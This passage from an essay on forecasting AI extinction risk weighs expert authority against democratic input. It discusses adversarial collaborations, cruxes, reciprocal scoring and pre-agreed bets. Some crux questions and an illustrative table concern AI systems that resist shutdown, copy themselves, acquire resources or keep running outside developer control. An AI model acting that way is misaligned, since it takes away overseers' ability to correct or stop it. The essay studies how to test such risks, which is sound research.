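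Friedman's preferred remedy, relying more on "exit", is a poor fit for global risks. He wants to let people leave jobs, products and places that make them unhappy, because they can judge their own lives better than they can judge society. But nobody can exit from a catastrophe that affects the whole planet, and nobody could learn from a wrong choice after an extinction. He allows that some public goods still need collective decisions, and protection from global dangers would have to be one of them. His argument is therefore a reason for caution in predicting the effects of AI policy, but it does not show that governments should have no AI policy.

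### Would a better record entitle experts to rule?

Estlund's answer is no. He accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know better which these are, but he denies that this knowledge justifies their ruling. On his view, even a forecaster with a perfect record would need a justification for power that all qualified points of view could accept. The sceptic's argument about forecasting records is therefore not needed to reject rule by experts, though it does bear on whether to believe them.

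The philosopher Jason Brennan defends epistocracy in *Against Democracy* (2016). He avoids Estlund's objection by arguing that incompetence disqualifies people from ruling others, not that knowledge entitles anyone to rule. Brennan thinks citizens have a right not to live under decisions made by an ignorant electorate, much as a defendant has a right not to be convicted by a jury that didn't listen to the evidence. He suggests several remedies, including extra votes for people who pass a test of basic political knowledge.

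Tetlock's findings support Brennan only in part. The undergraduates' poor scores suggest that knowing very little makes judgment worse. But knowledge beyond that of an attentive newspaper reader added almost nothing to accuracy, so the findings are no reason to give a specialist in AI more votes than any other well-informed citizen. Brennan's principle that only bodies of proven competence may decide would also bar everyone, including experts on distant risks, from deciding about extinction, since no group has proved that it judges such risks well. Yet somebody has to decide, because leaving AI alone is also a decision.

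Cremer and Kemp give three reasons why citizens should take part. The first is that safeguarding humanity's future is a communal project, so nobody's values should be excluded without a compelling argument. Even the definition of existential risk depends on values. Nick Bostrom's influential definition includes any permanent failure to reach an advanced stage of technology, so a peaceful world that lasted a billion years without much new technology would count as a catastrophe, though most people would probably disagree. An expert who gives a probability of "existential catastrophe" in this sense is combining a forecast with a moral opinion. The 2022 tournament avoided this by having forecasters estimate only how many people would die or survive.

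A second argument for citizens' assemblies is that diverse groups judge better than uniform ones, even if each member is less accurate. This can happen when members' errors point in different directions and partly cancel out. If the true probability is 10% and three like-minded experts say 14%, 15% and 16%, their average is five points too high. Three people who say 2%, 10% and 21% make larger errors on average, but their combined estimate of 11% is only one point too high. Averaging cannot remove an error that everyone shares, however, and when the tournament's organizers showed members of the public a list of rare events, their answers to the question about AI all shifted in the same direction. The case for citizens' assemblies is therefore much stronger for deciding which risks are acceptable than for estimating how large they are.

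Their third reason is that democracy can safeguard against harmful responses. An expert who gives weight to trillions of possible future people might accept a billion deaths now for a tiny gain in humanity's long-term prospects, but voters who could be among the dead are unlikely to agree. Voters don't need to be good at forecasting to provide this protection, though it is weaker when a policy's harms fall on a minority or on people abroad.

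Citizens still need someone to explain what AI systems can do. RadicalxChange's *Why I Am Not A Technocrat* (2019) argues that technical experts have a critical role as long as they contribute their knowledge to a wider democratic conversation, and that pursuing independent power distracts them from that role. This arrangement is consistent with both Estlund's argument and the forecasting evidence. It also requires more of experts than stating a probability, which citizens can only accept or reject. Experts have to give explanations that citizens can question.

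### What experts can still claim

The sceptical argument is strongest against probability forecasts. Hubinger says the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade is above 10%, but neither a forecasting record nor a tested theory supports that figure over a much lower one. His statement is still evidence that someone who knows these systems well finds the danger serious, and anyone who had thought the danger absurd should reconsider. It adds little for people who have already heard similar warnings from Hubinger's colleagues.

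A poor forecasting record weakens experts' claims about mechanisms much less than it weakens their forecasts. AI researchers have authority on whether a model can deceive its users or resist correction, because they can test this on existing models. They have less authority on whether people could stop a hostile system, because that also depends on armies, power grids and governments.

Conditional claims have to be judged case by case. Christiano's claim that people would lose control of superintelligence without better alignment methods draws on his own field, though it extends what is known about current systems to systems nobody has built. A claim that a treaty or a licensing law would prevent this loss of control is mostly about how people will behave, so Friedman's doubts apply to it fully. A machine learning specialist is no more credible on that question than a diplomat or an economist,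 and quite possibly less.

A poor forecasting record does not reduce whatever authority experts have on what matters most, because forecasting skill has no bearing on questions such as what the present generation owes to later ones. Experts can point out mistakes in other people's reasoning about value, as Thorstad does with his model of future centuries.

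## How can a judgment about a distant risk be tested before the outcome is known?

Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 until 2100, and the 2022 tournament found no link between short-range accuracy and beliefs about extinction. Researchers, many of them working with Tetlock, have therefore looked for other tests of long-range judgment that give results within a few years.

### Questions that would change people's minds

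In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. Eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had put the chance of extinction by AI this century below 1%. The other eleven were AI safety researchers and well-informed generalists whom the organizers expected to put it above 10%. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call the project an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents agree beforehand what evidence would change their views. The journal *Risk Analysis* published their article on it in 2025.

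The participants estimated the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting a million years. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on reading, written debate and video calls, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to the political reaction to recent AI advances. Misunderstanding probably does not explain the remaining gap, because each group could summarize the other's arguments much as the other group did.

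The participants' main task was to find cruxes, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would most change their forecasts for 2100. They and the organizers came up with about 250 ideas. The organizers turned the best into 33 questions for ten-minute forecasts and four for longer study.

A crux is valuable if the event is reasonably likely and knowing whether it happens would change the forecast a lot. In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, Alice gives a 20% chance of catastrophe by 2100 and a 35% chance that AI will try to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. She would raise her forecast of catastrophe to 28% if AI did this and lower it to 15.7% if it did not. The value of the crux is the average improvement in her log score from knowing the answer. Her expected log score, where lower is better, would improve from 0.500 to 0.490. Knowing for certain whether the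 catastrophe will happen would bring the score to zero, so this crux provides about 2% of the improvement that perfect knowledge would. That was enough to put it among the concerned group's better questions.

The researchers also calculated how far the answer to each question would narrow the gap between two people's forecasts. By this measure, the best question was whether METR or a similar organization would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can devise ways to copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. The table shows the forecasts of the pair for whom this question had a typical effect.

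| Forecast | Sceptic | Concerned participant |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the answer is "yes" | 15% | 31.5% |
| Catastrophe by 2100, before knowing | 0.20% | 22.9% |
| Catastrophe by 2100, if "yes" | 0.22% | 30.5% |
| Catastrophe by 2100, if "no" | 0.196% | 19.4% |

The two are 22.7 percentage points apart. A "yes" on the best crux would widen the gap to about 30 points, and a "no" would narrow it to about 19. Rosenberg and colleagues combine the pair's chances of a "yes" into 22%, so the gap would average about 21.7 points afterwards. That is a reduction of only about one point, or 5% on the researchers' logarithmic measure.

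Even that point depends on the pair predicting the crux differently, which any useful crux requires. If the concerned participant's 31.5% is right, the average gap stays at 22.7 points, because coherent forecasters cannot expect new evidence to move them in a particular direction.

Several popular indicators were not useful as cruxes. The median member of each group would not have changed their estimate of the risk if American economic growth averaged 4% a year until 2030, or if the government required tests of AI systems before release. If AI solved novel mathematical problems by 2030, that would also matter little, raising the sceptics' median from 0.10% to 0.12% and lowering the concerned group's from about 24% to 20%. Judging by those answers, the proofs of 2026 should have changed few minds about the danger.

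Each group's most informative question was about people it already trusted. For the sceptics, it was whether the median superforecaster in 2030 would put the probability of extinction by AI at 5% or more. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates. The median sceptic considered that second question irrelevant. Such questions are of little use to an outsider who doesn't know which group to trust.

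Much of the remaining disagreement was about timing. Both groups gave roughly a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work. But the concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The concerned group put the chance of a wider set of terrible outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population, at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. The groups also relied on different reference classes. The sceptics reasoned from the usual slowness of change, and the concerned group from the species that died out after humans arrived. Events before 2030 can do little to settle which reference class is better.

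Cruxes also rely on people to predict how an event would change their beliefs, which they do badly. An event is a poor test of a belief if the people who hold it can't say whether the event would strengthen or weaken it. One question was whether AI would kill large and increasing numbers of people in two separate incidents by 2030. In ten-minute forecasts, the concerned group's median chance of catastrophe if this happened was 37%. When participants spent about an hour on the question, the median was 17% if this happened, lower than the 23% they gave if it did not. Their individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%.

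Better ways of finding questions may help. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Conditional Trees* describes a method in which experts draw simplified networks of linked probabilities. Interviews with 21 AI specialists and three superforecasters produced 75 questions. The questions due to be resolved in 2030 were on average nine times as informative as AI questions from two forecasting platforms. Eight superforecasters supplied the forecasts behind that comparison, so the comparison shows what would change superforecasters' minds, not necessarily anyone else's.

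### Paying forecasters to predict one another

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to reward effort on questions that nobody can resolve. An organizer divides forecasters with good records into two separate groups and pays each person according to how close their answer is to the other group's median. If everyone expects the other group to work hard and answer honestly, the best way to match its median is to work out the true answer.

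In a test of the method in early June 2021, 1,284 people forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including Covid-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. They were randomly assigned to three groups, which were told that prizes would depend on accuracy, on closeness to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, or on a lottery. The table gives median errors on a standardized scale.

| Basis of the prize | Error in best guess | Error across the full range of estimates |
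|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (Brier scoring) | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Closeness to the superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 |

Reciprocal scoring matched ordinary scoring on best guesses and did slightly but significantly worse on the full range. Both clearly beat the lottery.

This is good evidence that the method gets people to make an effort, but weaker evidence that it would work for extinction. The superforecasters on the panel were competing for prizes based on what happened on 30 June, so participants who imitated them were indirectly trying to predict the actual outcome. A panel making forecasts for 2100 can't be rewarded for accuracy in the same way, because the outcome won't be known for decades.

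The model behind the method also assumes that each forecaster's information is right on average. If everyone has read the same mistaken paper, their answers will cluster around the same wrong number and all be rewarded. Karger and colleagues reply that forecasters with strong records can expect one another to be unbiased, but a record on elections and oil prices doesn't show that they are unbiased about human extinction. An AI expert who believes the risk is 3%, and expects a panel of superforecasters to say 0.38%, earns most by writing 0.38%, but would earn most by writing 3% if the panel were made up of AI experts.

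Forecasters might also leave out what only they know. Karger and colleagues suggest large teams as a remedy. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a useful fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This remedy fails for a confidential safety test inside an AI company, which outsiders have almost no chance of finding. Friends in opposite groups could also collude, or everyone could settle on an easy answer such as zero. To counter these dangers, Karger and colleagues suggest anonymity, monitoring and at least one participant whom the others know to be diligent.

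In their later paper on existential risk, Karger and colleagues argue that the approach could save many lives even if it improves judgment only one to five years ahead. Improving judgment over that period is a more plausible use for the approach than choosing between two estimates for 2100.

### Do the numbers fit together?

Some mistakes are visible without any outcome. A forecaster's chance of extinction by 2100 cannot be lower than the same person's chance by 2050, and if the yearly risk is steady it should grow roughly as the compounding formula requires. Forecasts about cruxes must also fit together. If C is the crux and U is the catastrophe,

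P(U) = P(C) × P(U | C) + P(not C) × P(U | not C).

A sceptic who puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.1% therefore can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of learning something that would raise the estimate to 1%. Rosenberg and colleagues discarded 13 answers, about 2% of the total, because they were incoherent.

Coherence doesn't guarantee accuracy, since someone who answers 0% for every date passes all these checks. Tetlock and colleagues add that incoherent forecasters can be lucky. Someone who starts too high, at 50% for five years, may end up close to the truth by rising too slowly, to 60% for both 10 and 25 years. The proliferation experts were both coherent and accurate, but they are only one group forecasting one subject. Coherence is therefore only a weak reason to believe a forecast, though incoherence is still a good reason to send one back to its author.

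### Forecasts about policies

It can be misleading to test advice by comparing two forecasts, one if a government adopts a policy and one if it doesn't. The difference between them can have the opposite sign from the policy's actual effect. Karger and colleagues give the example of mask mandates during the Covid-19 pandemic. Governments were most likely to impose them where many people were dying, so a forecaster could expect more deaths with a mandate while believing that masks save lives.

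The same thing could happen with a law to license powerful AI systems. Suppose nobody knows yet whether AI is dangerous, and the law is much more likely to pass if it is.

| | AI is dangerous | AI is fairly safe |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that this is the case | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that the law passes | 80% | 10% |
| Risk of catastrophe with the law | 6% | 0.5% |
| Risk of catastrophe without it | 8% | 1% |

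The law reduces the risk in both cases. Yet a forecaster who believes these numbers should give a 5.4% chance of catastrophe if the law passes and 2.3% if it does not, because its passage is a sign that AI is dangerous. Most participants in the 2023 collaboration seem to have treated each event as a sign of what the world would be like in 2030, so their answers do not show which policies they thought would help.

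Karger and colleagues asked two teams of a dozen strong forecasters to estimate American Covid-19 deaths under 11 separate policies and two combinations, with reciprocal scoring as the incentive. The forecasters were to assume that the government adopted the policy immediately and that everything else stayed the same at first. The researchers report that the resulting ranking holds up well against later studies of what such policies did. Nobody will be able to make that comparison for a policy against extinction, though researchers could check its nearer effects, such as whether companies comply with it.

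### Bets agreed in advance

Many of Tetlock's experts explained away their failures. Tetlock and colleagues therefore want rival schools to negotiate what they call Bayesian reputational bets, and to keep "Lakatosian scorecards" that encourage them to honour those bets. The scorecards are named after Imre Lakatos, a philosopher who distinguished research programmes that predict new facts from those that only explain away old failures.

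The METR question shows what such a bet could look like. The median concerned participant gave it a 25% chance of a "yes" and the median sceptic 1%. A "yes" would favour the concerned group's view of near-term AI by 25 to 1, while a "no" would favour the sceptics' by only 1.3 to 1 (0.99/0.75). Each side would also have to say, before the answer is known, how far it will revise its estimate for 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute leaves open how much success in forecasting 2030 should count towards trust about 2100, so the two sides would have to negotiate that.

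People may not revise their forecasts as they said they would. In 2023 the concerned participants often said that new policies would hardly change their forecasts, yet some lowered them substantially within weeks as governments began to pay attention. Isch, Clark and Tetlock (2025) asked scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations whether anyone's beliefs had shifted, and reported the answers in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none, and 41% gave complicated answers. A public scorecard can't force people to change their minds, but readers can use it to see who promised to and didn't.

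### Testing one claim about AI

Hubinger, for example, claims that AI has a more than 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade. In his mechanism, AI helps to build ever more capable successors that escape control, and researchers can test parts of this long before 2036. The table lists five questions, with probabilities invented for illustration, for an author who holds this view and for a critic. The last two columns show how strongly each answer would favour the author or the critic.

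| Question | Author | Critic | "Yes" favours author by | "No" favours critic by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2028, will METR report an AI system that succeeds at least 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert 160 hours? | 80% | 60% | 1.3 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| By the end of 2029, will outside auditors confirm that an AI system, without human help, has designed and trained a better model than its developer's staff could with the same computing power? | 60% | 20% | 3 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
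| By the end of 2028, will METR or a government institute find that a newly released model resists shutdown, without instructions to do so, in at least 5% of 1,000 or more trials? | 50% | 10% | 5 to 1 | 1.8 to 1 |
| If so, will that developer's newest model still do this in more than 0.5% of fresh trials a year later? | 70% | 30% | 2.3 to 1 | 2.3 to 1 |
| By the end of 2029, will an AI system keep running outside its developer's control for 30 days while people try to stop it? | 15% | 1% | 15 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 |

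The question about whether a developer can fix the problem matters because finding resistance to shutdown could be either worrying or reassuring. Some concerned participants in 2023 said they would be less worried if testers caught such behaviour, since that would show the tests worked. It would be harder to feel reassured if the resistance survived a year of attempts to remove it.

Both people should then commit to how they will revise their estimates. Suppose the author's overall estimate is 10%, and the author sees a 50% chance that a model resists shutdown. A promise to move to 15% if one does and to 5% if none does is coherent, because the two average 10%. A promise to move to 25% if one does would be incoherent, because half of 25% already exceeds 10%. A critic whose overall estimate is 0.5% could promise to rise to 5% at most. The author should also say how the risk is spread over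 the decade. If only one percentage point of the 10% falls before 2030, reaching 2030 safely is almost no evidence against the forecast.

The two sides should choose a judge they both accept, and cancel a question if nobody runs the necessary test, so that a company's silence does not count as a "no". The exact criteria also matter. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the 2023 project objected that one requirement in the project's main crux was far harder than the others and would take a team of human engineers to meet.

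"No" answers to all four unconditional questions would favour the critic by about 8 to 1 if the questions were independent. The real figure would be lower, because a single slowdown in AI progress could produce all four answers. Five questions are also far too few to measure anyone's general forecasting skill. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* estimates that it takes about 100 to tell consistently accurate forecasters from lucky ones. These five can still test the author's account of how the danger would develop, and whether the author keeps a promise. If no model has resisted shutdown by the end of 2028 and the estimate for 2036 is still 10%, the author should show readers what other evidence has pushed it back up. An author who has no such evidence deserves less trust, as does a critic who ignores a "yes".
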